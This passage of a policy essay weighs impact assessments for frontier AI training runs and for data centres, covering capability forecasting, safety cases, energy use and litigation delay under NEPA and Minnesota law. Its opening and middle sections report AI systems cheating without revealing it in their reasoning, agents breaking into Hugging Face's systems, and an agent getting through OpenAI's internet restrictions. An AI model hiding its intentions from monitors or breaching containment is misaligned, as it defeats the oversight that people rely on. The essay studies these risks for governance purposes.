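During the run, automated monitors read the model's written reasoning and check its actions. They work only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. For example, a model that cheats without mentioning it is harder to catch than one that writes that it intends to cheat. OpenAI therefore also measures how "monitorable" each model is. An assessment could set a minimum level of monitorability and require the developer to stop the run if the model fell below it.

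For now these measures are only promises, as Greystoke's first measures at Iver were, because training runs don't need approval and so no authority can attach conditions to them.

### How well developers can predict a model

The hardest part of the assessment would be forecasting what the new model can do. Developers can predict some things very well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But on one test of reasoning about decisions, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

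An accurate forecast of a model's loss isn't enough to predict whether the model can carry out an attack. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it completes the attack in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of attempts. At 90 per cent a step the figure is 35 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 60 per cent. A small error in the forecast for each step therefore becomes a large error in the forecast for the whole attack. This example is simplified, since in a real attack a model can retry a failed step.

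Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Astra was the successor to a model OpenAI knew well, yet it did worse on honesty and on staying within its instructions, presumably without OpenAI intending it. But OpenAI found signs of Astra's hacking ability weeks before release by testing the model. These are only two cases from one company, but they suggest that developers can learn far more about dangerous abilities from a partly trained model than from a plan for one. There is no good record of forecasts made before frontier runs to compare with the results. Requiring developers to publish their forecasts along with the later test results would start to build one.

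### Is it worth checking before training?

A model can do harm before it is released, as two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 showed. In July, agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The second incident was much less serious, but a check just before release would have come too late to prevent either. An unreleased model can also be stolen or help to build its successor.

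A second reason to check early is the one Stevens gave for impact statements in general, that the facts should be known before anyone commits the money. A developer that has already paid for months of computation has a strong incentive to judge the result acceptable.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between models, though it describes both practices as "nascent". But it also argues that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, which is the main objection to a study written before the run. If nobody knows what the model will be able to do, the study may contain only generalities. It could also do harm if officials treated a confident forecast as permission and then looked less closely at the tests.

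The objection is right about the forecast, but most of the assessment doesn't require an accurate one. Before a run starts, the developer can establish whether the training environment has a route to the internet, who can copy the weights, when the tests will take place, and which results would lead it to stop the run. Containment has to work for the most capable model the run might plausibly produce, much as the Boston laboratory's final assessment had to cover contagious organisms as well as anthrax. But researchers had already measured how those organisms spread, and nobody can measure a model before it exists. A short study of containment before the run, followed by tests of the model at fixed points, would therefore be more useful than a long prediction.

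### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty on developers before training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will, which may be before the run begins. The notice is not a study of the model's risks. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including the computation used and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models from theft. These rules apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they mostly do not cover models that never leave the company.

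A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at set points during development, and to send the AI Office a report before release.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Release rules miss this use, but developers don't have to submit a summary before it begins. New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

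Illinois' SB 315 is another of these laws. ARI counts three states that require developers to publish safety frameworks, and objects that the laws don't guarantee adequate frameworks. The objection resembles the complaint about NEPA's procedural duty, because a company can comply fully by publishing a weak plan and following it.

The European and Californian rules leave a lot out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with them, applies the required risk assessment to models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model will get round human oversight.

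| Rule | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice, if the developer knows the run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Mostly outside the Act | Risk assessment, tests, documentation including energy |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | No approval; tests at set points once development is under way | Risk assessment through the model's life | Report to the AI Office |
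| California SB 53 | No study of the run | Regular summaries to the state, not tied to the start of use | Public report |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No study of the run | Published safety framework | Public report |
| Illinois SB 315 | No study of the run | Published safety framework | Published safety framework |
| OpenAI's safety cases (voluntary) | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Safety review | Safety review |
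| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Mandatory tests; authorities could block release |

Amodei's plan would do much more than require study. His fifth principle would allow training or deployment to be blocked when models reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". NEPA has no substantive limit of this kind. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has begun assessing the risks of its own training and internal use, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

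Some critics of the proposal fear that strict rules would entrench established companies, including Anthropic. Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A study that ends in permission to train such a model would not satisfy them. Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, but Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

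### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, eight days after the chatbot incident, OpenAI proposed a different kind of document in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, developers would have to complete structured safety documentation covering technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

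An impact assessment under NEPA leaves the agency free to approve a harmful project, whereas whoever writes a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough. If the argument fails, the project should stop. But a safety case needn't consider whether a smaller run would be enough, or what the neighbours think. A good assessment of a training run would need the impact assessment's comparison of alternatives and the safety case's burden of proof.

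The idea of applying safety cases to development as well as release predates OpenAI's proposal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development. In 2026 a leading company began to do this. By November, OpenAI reported that it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

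The word "continuing" in the September proposal matters because a rule that applies before a run continues lets the developer use evidence from the partly trained model, which avoids much of the forecasting problem. Such a rule offers less protection at the start of a run, although reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model that the developer can test.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The company writes the case, reviews it and decides whether it is good enough, although a committee of its foundation's board has oversight. The blogger thezvi doubted that the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out fully, and both judgements seem fair. A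 law could keep the safety case but have someone other than the developer decide whether it is good enough.

### The electricity for one run

An assessment of a training run could also report its energy use, which developers rarely publish. Estimating the energy for the example run requires three assumptions: each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of the peak rate of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip; each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, network and cooling; and the developer finishes in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, without losing work to failures.

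- Chip time: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours
- Energy: 350 million chip-hours × 1.4 kilowatts = about 490 gigawatt-hours (GWh)
- Average power: 490 GWh ÷ 2,400 hours = about 200 megawatts

The run would need about 145,000 chips. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, so these figures may be too high for a run that starts in 2027. If efficiency doubled, the energy and power would halve. The same method gives the electricity needed at the legal thresholds.

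| Size of run (FLOP) | Energy | Average power over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 10 GWh | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ (California, ARI) | 97 GWh | 40 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (example) | 490 GWh | 200 megawatts |

Officials can't tell from a building permit whether a data centre will host such a run. The gigawatt campus described earlier, which draws 800 megawatts on average, could use a quarter of that power for the example run and the rest to answer users' questions, and its electricity meter would read the same if it did no training. The developer could also split the run between two 100-megawatt sites. Smaller runs are even easier to miss. The 90-megawatt data centre planned at Iver could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 45 days at full power, and a 4-megawatt site could reach the EU's threshold in 100 days. A large data centre may also never host a frontier run. Officials who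 want to know about a run therefore have to ask the developer or the company that rents out the chips. The senators' framework of 2024 would have made companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing report it.

Public energy figures are too old to help much. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, cite an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, a model from 2020. The example run would use about 380 times as much. The paper also notes that developers haven't published the full energy use of several recent frontier models, and calls for mandatory disclosure for large-scale training. Its suggested disclosure thresholds are the authors' own and aren't based on measurements.

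A disclosure rule would work best if it used the same threshold as the safety rules, so that one notice covered both. It should also require the run's location. Training GPT-3 emitted an estimated 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. BLOOM, a model of about the same size, used a third of the electricity but emitted only 25 tonnes, largely because its grid was cleaner. At BLOOM's emissions per unit of electricity, the example run would emit about 28,000 tonnes, and at GPT-3's, about 210,000. The two estimates use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that reporting energy use alone would leave out most of what determines emissions.

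Disclosure for training would still leave out a large part of a model's footprint. Bahi and colleagues conclude that answering users can consume at least as much energy over a model's life as training it. An agent that calls a model many times for one task can use ten or more times the energy of a single answer. A developer can estimate a training run's electricity use quite accurately before it begins, but can't know how many people will use the model.

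## How an assessment delays a project

An assessment can delay a project in several ways. Somebody has to prepare the study, and may make it longer than necessary in case opponents sue. The public then needs time to comment, and the authority to decide. If opponents do sue, the case takes time, and the court may issue an injunction, which in these disputes is an order to stop work while the case continues. If the authority loses, it has to redo the study. Google's planned data centre at Pine Island, Minnesota, experienced all of these except the unnecessary lengthening of the study.

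### Pine Island, stage by stage

The project, known as Skyway, would put at least 100 acres of data centre on a 482-acre site. Minnesota's environmental policy act required the city to review it. The city chose a streamlined procedure that studies the kinds of development an area might contain, with extra steps if someone already plans a large specific project there. It issued the scoping document on 4 March 2025 and approved the final study on 16 September, according to Goodhue County District Court's *Order and Memorandum Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Two 30-day comment periods took up about two of those six months.

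The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA) sued on 16 October. In December it asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction, because site work seemed to be starting. Judge Patrick Biren refused because MCEA did not yet face irreparable harm, as construction was unlikely before July 2026. The city then issued a permit. On 22 May 2026, with construction weeks away, Biren granted the order.

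His main reason was that a ruling on MCEA's challenge would have no effect once building began. The city had also failed to respond properly to a request for its records. It had released emails with links to documents that MCEA couldn't open, and had given no written legal reason for withholding them.

Biren also found that MCEA might win. Records MCEA had obtained suggested that the city had known all along that it was reviewing one large project for one client. In November 2024 the city's administrator signed a non-disclosure agreement with Ryan Companies, the developer. In February 2025 Ryan sent the city talking points about a campus for "a single client", and in May the client approved the draft study before the public saw it. Google's name became public only in February 2026. The final study gave a dictionary definition of a data centre instead of describing the planned one, and listed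 measures to limit noise that "may be considered".

Minnesota courts set a low bar at this stage. Biren found only "possible success on the merits" and did not rule that the study was inadequate.

The case ended in a settlement on 28 October 2026. Google and Ryan must now analyse the project's water use, energy use, noise and light under the supervision of the state's Pollution Control Agency, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026). The city's earlier approvals stand, but nobody may build until both the city and the agency approve a plan to reduce the harm.

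The lawsuit lasted just over a year, but its first eight months didn't delay construction, which wasn't due to start until July. If the new review takes seven months, as Hermantown, another Minnesota city, expected for a similar repeat, construction could begin in late May 2027, about eleven months late. The city and the developer could probably have avoided much of this delay by describing the project accurately in 2025. The lawsuit produced a fuller study and a plan that needs approval, so it doesn't look like a delaying tactic, though nobody yet knows whether the design will change.

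### A formula for expected delay

A simple formula combines these stages:

Expected delay = preparation + chance of a suit × (length of the suit + chance of losing × time to redo the study)

Suppose, for illustration, that preparing an assessment takes one year, including the time for comments and the decision. Suppose also that opponents sue 30 per cent of the time, a suit lasts 1.5 years, the authority loses 20 per cent of suits, and redoing the assessment after a loss takes another year. The expected delay is then 1 + 0.3 × (1.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 1.51 years.

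The average hides a wide spread.

| Outcome | Chance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sues | 70% | 1 year |
| Opponents sue and lose | 24% | 2.5 years |
| Opponents sue and win | 6% | 3.5 years |

In this example, most projects wait one year, nearly a third wait at least two and a half years, and none waits a year and a half.

The formula counts all the time spent on preparation as delay, but a developer can often design the building and wait for a grid connection during that time. If the connection would take two years anyway, a one-year study may add no delay.

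The example also assumes that work stops during a suit. Anderson (2026), a lawyer at MCEA, explains in *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases* that filing a suit in Minnesota doesn't by itself stop a developer from obtaining permits or building. Anderson had asked for an injunction only at Pine Island. If a developer built throughout the suit and stopped only after losing, the expected delay would fall to 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.06 years.

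But a lawsuit can delay a project even without an injunction. In September 2025 MCEA challenged the city of Faribault's decision that a 500,000-square-foot data centre didn't need a full environmental impact statement. The project stayed on hold during the case, although no judge had ordered it to stop. Anderson doesn't say why, but a developer that builds during a suit risks having to stop or change a half-finished building. According to CBS News' *Development of data center in Faribault slowed by Minnesota Court of Appeals*, the state's appeals court sent the decision back to the city in June 2026, and the developer, Archer Datacenters, said it would work out more definite details of its design.

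Redoing the study can take much longer than the formula gives if the authority must also repeat its approvals, as in Imperial County. Opponents can also sue again over the new study, as in Hermantown. MCEA and a residents' group sued over that city's first study in November 2025, then agreed to put their suit on hold after the city decided to redo it. They later went to court over the second study, according to KAXE's *Environmental groups sue Hermantown, Google, over data center review*.

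Repeated suits are easy to add to the formula. Let D be the average delay after a study is finished, and suppose every new study carries the same risks as the last. Then:

D = chance of a suit × (length of the suit + chance of losing × (time to redo the study + D))

With the numbers above, the chance to sue again raises D only from 0.51 years to 0.54, because few projects lose even once. But if determined opponents are 90 per cent likely to sue each time and have an even chance of winning, it raises D from 1.8 years to 3.3.

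### Writing the study for a judge

Officials who write a study can't be sure whether anyone will sue over it or which omission a judge might object to. Cautious officials therefore add material to every study, including material that won't affect the decision. This defensive over-documentation delays even projects that nobody challenges.

Suppose the padding adds three months to each study and halves the chance of losing a suit, from 20 per cent to 10. The expected delay rises from 1.51 years to 1.25 + 0.3 × (1.5 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.73 years. The padding would reduce the expected delay only if it also discouraged opponents from suing, cutting the chance of a suit from 30 per cent to below about 16.

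Officials may pad the study anyway, because a loss in court embarrasses the agency and makes its staff do the work twice, while the developer pays most of the cost of the extra three months.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh made a similar argument in the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision of 2025. He wrote that intrusive rulings by lower courts had made agencies afraid of litigation, so they took longer and wrote longer impact statements. The impact statement in that case, for a railway in Utah, ran to more than 3,600 pages. The length alone doesn't show how much was padding, because a railway through mountains has many real effects to describe.

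A longer study is also not always padded. The Pine Island study was vulnerable because it left out basic facts about the project, and adding them would have helped the city council as well as a judge. Padding is material that an official would leave out if nobody could sue. Outsiders will find it hard to identify because the official will rarely admit to it.

### When the delay is enough to defeat a project

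A developer depends on promises with time limits. A bank may commit to lend only until a certain date, and a utility may give the developer's place on the grid to somebody else if the developer misses its deadlines. A customer may be free to leave if the building isn't ready on time.

Delay also costs money because AI chips lose value quickly. If a company has ordered $5 billion of chips and expects them to be useful for five years, it loses about $1 billion for each year they sit unused because the building is not ready. The company can try to postpone the order or put the chips in another building, but if it uses another building, it may no longer need the delayed one.

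A delay therefore matters most if it goes past the first of these deadlines. Suppose the developer in the example loses its place on the grid after two years. The expected delay is 1.5 years, but there is a 30 per cent chance of a suit, and any suit would take the project past the deadline. A lender who sees that risk may refuse to lend, which would stop the project even if nobody sued.

Apple's planned data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland, is the best-known case of a company abandoning a data centre because of delay. In February 2015, Apple announced that it would spend €1.7 billion on two data centres, one at Athenry and the other near Viborg in Denmark, and open both in 2017 (Apple 2015).

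| Date | Athenry | Viborg |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Apple applies, with an impact statement | |
| September 2015 | County council grants permission | |
| August 2016 | National planning board confirms it after appeals | Construction begins during the year |
| October 2017 | High Court rejects the objectors' challenge | |
| May 2018 | Supreme Court agrees to hear an appeal; Apple abandons the project | |
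| 2019 | Supreme Court rejects the appeal in April | Apple dismisses its building contractor |
| September 2020 | | Data centre is online |

The county council took five months to decide and the planning board another eleven. The case then went on for 21 months before Apple gave up. The Irish Times' *Apple scraps plan for €850 million data centre in Athenry* quotes the company as saying, "Delays in the approval process have forced us to make other plans."

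The objectors' main argument, a serious one, was that the board had assessed only the first data hall, while Apple's long-term plan had eight, which they said would add 6 to 8 per cent to demand on the national grid. The High Court held that the board would have been wrong to speculate about later phases, according to Irish Legal News' *Court rejects application brought against proposed Apple data centre in Athenry*. The Supreme Court later agreed unanimously that the board did not have to assess the whole plan.

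One of the three challengers, the businessman Brian McDonagh, had been trying to build his own data centre in County Wicklow and had earlier tried to sell land to Apple, according to DatacenterDynamics (2018). The High Court found that he lived too far from Athenry to bring the case. The other two were local residents, and their case didn't depend on his.

The objectors therefore lost in every court, but Apple never built the data centre. The litigation nearly fits the definition of a delay tool, because it changed neither the study nor the permission. It did settle a point of law that matters to other Irish projects built in phases, which is why the Supreme Court heard the appeal after Apple had withdrawn.

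The Danish project gives some support to Apple's explanation, because Apple was already building at Viborg in 2016 while the Irish permission was on its way to court. But Viborg also ran late. In July 2017 Apple still expected to open it that year, according to Fortune (2017), but it opened about three years later. Apple blamed its contractor, which had missed two deadlines. Apple also cancelled a second Danish data centre, at Aabenraa, after missed deadlines, as DatacenterDynamics reports. If Athenry had started in August 2016 and taken as long as Viborg, it too would have opened in about 2020.

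Apple evidently could tolerate a three-year delay at a site where it was already building. At Athenry it had spent much less and still didn't know when it could start, so leaving cost it less. Martin Shanahan, the head of Ireland's foreign investment agency, said that investors want certainty about timing more than about the outcome, according to RTÉ's *Apple data centre objectors lose Supreme Court appeal*. His agency competes for such projects, so he had a reason to press for faster decisions, but Apple's behaviour is consistent with his remark.

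Judicial review continues to delay data centres in Ireland. It has stalled the campus that Art Data Centres plans outside Ennis, in County Clare, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Data centre projects in Ireland face legal challenge impact* (2026). The firm expects a newer case to delay planning decisions more widely. In that case, three environmental groups are challenging the national grid connection policy for data centres, which would let new ones get up to 20 per cent of their energy from non-renewable sources. On 23 March 2026 the High Court had no time to consider whether the case could go ahead, and adjourned it for five weeks. A challenge to a policy could make developers wait even if nobody has objected to their own projects.

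### Bargaining with the threat of a suit

If delay is expensive, a developer may pay an opponent not to sue. Suppose each year of delay costs $10 million. In the example above, a suit that stops work adds 1.5 years, plus a 20 per cent chance of another year, so it costs the developer $17 million on average. The developer should be willing to pay up to that amount to avoid the suit, before counting legal fees.

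Even if the opponent had no chance of winning, the suit would last 1.5 years and cost $15 million. A hopeless case therefore gives the opponent nearly as much bargaining power as one with a real chance, unless the court can dismiss it quickly.

An opponent can use this leverage to get quieter fans or protection for a wetland, or to ask for something unrelated to the study. Many settlements are private, so it is hard to know how often this happens, but some bargains under CEQA are public.

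In June 2009 the New York Times compared two solar power plants planned in California. The state's Energy Commission reviewed such plants under a procedure equivalent to CEQA. A group called California Unions for Reliable Energy demanded that one developer, Ausra, study its plant's effects on animals including the short-nosed kangaroo rat. Ausra had refused to promise that only union workers would build the plant. BrightSource Energy, which had promised to hire union-friendly contractors, planned a larger plant in the habitat of the threatened desert tortoise. The group raised no objection to this plant and urged the commission to approve it quickly.

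The questions about the kangaroo rat may still have been useful to the commission. But the group's silence about the tortoise suggests that its objections depended on the labour agreement. If so, someone who read only the file would be misled about which plant did more harm.

The University of California, Berkeley made a much larger bargain in July 2021, when it agreed to pay the city about $82.6 million over 16 years. In return, the city dropped its lawsuits over the growth of the campus and promised not to challenge the university's new long-range development plan. The payment had some connection with the plan's effects, because more students put more pressure on city services. But the promise meant that the city would not test the plan's impact report in court.

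Bargaining can also improve a project. The university's 1986 settlement over the frost bacteria, also under CEQA, led to further studies before the test. Before Hermantown's city council approved Google's project on 30 October 2026, Google reduced its plan from four buildings to three, limited their height to 33 feet and agreed to monitor nearby private wells. It also withdrew a request for up to $80 million in tax breaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*. The residents sued, but they also filled council meetings and delayed the vote twice, so it is impossible to say how much of this was due to the lawsuit.

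Whether a bargain serves the public depends largely on what the opponent asks for. Height limits and well monitoring help the neighbours whether or not they joined the lawsuit, but a payment or a hiring promise may help only the group that threatened to sue.

### A ruling after the building is finished

Opponents of data centres have a good defence of injunctions. Without one, as Batt points out, a court may not rule that the review was inadequate until after the data centre is complete. If construction and the lawsuit start together, and construction takes one year while the suit takes 1.5, the ruling comes six months after the building is finished. The court can still order a new study, but it won't change where the data centre is.

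Construction of the Boston laboratory was already well under way when the state's highest court ruled against its environmental report. Vantage may also finish the Port Washington campus before a court decides the Sierra Club's suit.

If a case becomes moot once construction starts, a developer who expects to lose has a reason to start early. Opponents then have to ask for an injunction at the right time. At Pine Island, Biren thought December was too early because nobody was about to build, but by August it might have been too late to ask.

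An injunction can also harm a developer whose study was adequate, because the judge issues it before deciding the case. To cover that risk, the opponent puts up a bond, which the developer can claim if the injunction turns out to be improper. Ryan estimated that delay could cost it $5 million or more and asked for a bond of that size. Biren set it at $2,000, the minimum, partly because the city's poor handling of the records request was one reason for the order. If Ryan had won, $2,000 would have covered almost none of its loss. But if Biren had required $5 million and MCEA had been unable to raise it, construction could have started in July, before any court had decided whether the study was adequate.

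## How much delay assessments cause

The delay an assessment causes depends on how long the study takes, how often opponents sue, how long a suit lasts and how often the authority loses. Researchers have measured all four for NEPA, but most data centres fall outside NEPA, and there is much less evidence on them.

### How long a federal study takes

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 full impact statements that federal agencies finished in those 15 years. The council measured the time from an agency's public notice that it would write a statement to the publication of the final version.

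| Year finished | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in years | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

The median for the six years together was 2.8 years, about five months less than for 2010 to 2018. Over the full 15 years, agencies finished 542 statements within two years, but 15 others took between 13 and 14 years. After the final statement, agencies took a median of another 2.8 months to issue their decisions, although the regulations required them to wait only 30 days.

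These figures include time when nobody was working on the study. A developer may have run short of money or redesigned the project, or the agency may have been waiting for another agency. The council couldn't subtract these pauses because agencies hadn't recorded them consistently. It also left out statements that agencies withdrew, so a project abandoned after six years of study doesn't appear. Many of the statements finished in 2024 were started before Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, so it is too early to judge the deadline from them.

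Shorter reviews are far more common. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analysed about 32,000 federal reviews of energy projects. It was written for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes low-carbon energy. Of these reviews, 91 per cent were categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. Among low-carbon projects, a group that includes power lines, the median full statement took 33 months. The report gives the median environmental assessment as 10 months in one place and 421 days (about 14 months) for ordinary assessments in another, and the two figures are not obviously consistent. Many of the documents also lack a start or end date.

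Full statements that built on an earlier programmatic assessment took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary statements. But the sample was small, and the 593 days exclude the time the agency spent on the programmatic assessment.

### One suit in 450, or more than one in four

Two widely cited studies of NEPA lawsuits seem to contradict each other. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) used government records for 2001 to 2013 that summarise 1,499 court opinions. It found that opponents litigated only one in 450 NEPA decisions, and that the rate fell over the period. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) found lawsuits over 28 per cent of projects.

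Both can be right because they divide by different totals. Ruple and Race counted every kind of NEPA decision, including exclusions for things like minor repairs, while Bennon and Wilson counted only large projects that had needed a full impact statement. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 need full statements. If opponents sue over 16 of those 100 and over six of the other 9,900, the overall rate is 22 in 10,000, or about one in 450. But a project that needs a full statement has about a one in six chance of facing a lawsuit.

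The 16 in this example is close to the real figure. Bennon and Wilson report that Ruple and Race estimated that courts ruled on the adequacy of 16.1 per cent of full statements. That estimate excludes suits that the parties settled earlier, which is partly why Bennon and Wilson's figure is higher. The one-in-450 figure is also rough, because Ruple and Race had to estimate the total number of decisions from the number of full statements.

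Bennon and Wilson selected from the council's list 171 energy projects and 184 transport projects whose final statements appeared between 2010 and mid-2018. They searched legal databases and found suits against 100 of these projects, including 89 with a NEPA claim. Litigation rates varied widely between sectors.

| Type of project | Number in sample | Share sued over | Average review in years |
|---|---|---|---|
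| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 |
| Pipelines | 18 | 56% | 2.1 |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 |
| Power lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 |

*The article's text gives 50 per cent for pipelines.*

The 64 per cent figure for solar comes from 22 projects, all of which needed federal approval and a full statement. Zapatka and Landau note that about 95 per cent of American solar capacity is on private land and so generally has no NEPA review. The chance of a suit over an ordinary solar farm is therefore much lower than 64 per cent. An estimate based on the few data centres that need a federal study could likewise overstate the chance of a suit for data centres in general.

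Energy projects had shorter reviews and more lawsuits than transport projects. Bennon and Wilson attribute part of the difference to who pays. A private developer has its own money at risk while it waits, so it may prefer to finish the study quickly and risk a lawsuit. A highway department spends public money and can keep revising the study until it is hard to challenge in court. Ruple and Race similarly found that federal agencies that spent longer on their studies tended to face fewer challenges, and they warned that faster reviews might therefore bring more lawsuits. That is plausible, but agencies and sectors differ in many other ways, including what they build and who lives nearby, so neither comparison shows that a longer study prevents a lawsuit.

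### What the appeals cases can show

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants NEPA reform, examined 387 cases in the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. Agencies won about 80 per cent of them. An average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental study and the end of the appeal, or 3.9 years for energy projects. The institute concludes that NEPA litigation "overwhelmingly functions as a form of delay".

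Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, objects that appeals are only the second stage of litigation. Most cases start in a district court, and many end there. A sample of appeals therefore leaves out most of the short cases, so its average is too high for suits in general. A 2018 study of suits against the US Forest Service, which Bennon and Wilson cite, found a median of 534 days, about a year and a half, from filing to outcome. That figure is probably a better guide to an ordinary suit, although suits over logging may differ from suits over construction.

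The 4.2 years also doesn't measure lost building time. The institute counts from when the agency publishes its study, which may be months or years before anyone sues, and work can continue during a case unless a court stops it. In a government survey covering 2001 to 2013, federal agencies reported an average of 115 new NEPA suits and 32 injunctions a year. The two figures don't refer to exactly the same cases, but they suggest that courts ordered work to stop in a minority of suits. Some developers stop without a court order, as at Faribault, and the survey couldn't show how many.

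The agencies' high success rate is more certain. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) also counts appeals-court opinions on NEPA. Its annual totals for the same ten years add up to only 234, presumably because it uses a narrower definition, but in its 2022 review agencies still won 78 per cent. Most suits that reach a ruling on appeal therefore don't overturn the study. But the success rate leaves out suits that end before any appeal, some of which may lead to a settlement or a change to the design.

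The Breakthrough Institute has since widened its sample. *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 cases from district and appeals courts, which answers part of Legal Planet's objection. The institute acknowledges that the new report is still not a full catalogue.

We can use these measurements to roughly estimate the expected delay for a large project that needs a full federal statement. The study takes 2.8 years, and there is a 28 per cent chance of a suit, which takes 1.5 years and carries a 20 per cent chance of losing. We also assume that work stops during the suit and that redoing the study after a loss takes a year.

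2.8 + 0.28 × (1.5 + 0.2 × 1) = about 3.3 years

The inputs come from different agencies and periods, so the result could easily be wrong by a year. But on these figures, the study takes most of the time. Litigation adds only about half a year on average, though it adds a year and a half or more for the minority of projects that end up in court.

Bennon and Wilson draw almost the opposite lesson. They argue that the debate about reform focuses too much on the administrative process and neglects the courts, because judicial review affects even projects that nobody sues over. If officials spend an extra year on a study to protect it from a judge, the threat of litigation accounts for part of the 2.8 years. They found that projects with a supplementary statement were more likely to end up in court, perhaps because officials expected a suit and tried to prepare for it. But controversial projects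 may attract both more study and more suits. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the average study is written only to guard against lawsuits.

### Since the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

The Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision of May 2025 told judges to defer to agencies on the scope of their studies. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers, only a handful of cases had reached the appeals courts by December 2025, but lower courts seemed to be following the decision. The appeals courts for Texas and neighbouring states and for Washington, D.C. had both relied heavily on it to reject challenges to gas pipelines. The college thought the real test would come in the western courts, which cover a disproportionate share of federal land. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* also reports that appeals courts have so far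 mostly deferred to agencies.

Winning more lawsuits would do little by itself to reduce the delay agencies face. In the estimate above, cutting the chance of losing from 20 to 10 per cent reduces the expected delay by only ten days, because most suits already fail and even failed suits take time. The ruling could save much more time if it leads opponents to sue less often, judges to dismiss cases sooner, or officials to write shorter studies.

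In June 2026 the White House Council on Environmental Quality claimed broader progress. Its *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* counts 195 categorical exclusions that agencies have adopted since January 2025, and says that agencies now use exclusions more often. It also describes emergency procedures that let the Interior Department approve some energy and mining projects in under 28 days. These changes have probably shortened many reviews, but a count of exclusions doesn't measure how much time they saved or whether the projects qualified for them. Fast approvals also don't always last, and the Townsite approval in Nevada lasted less than four months.

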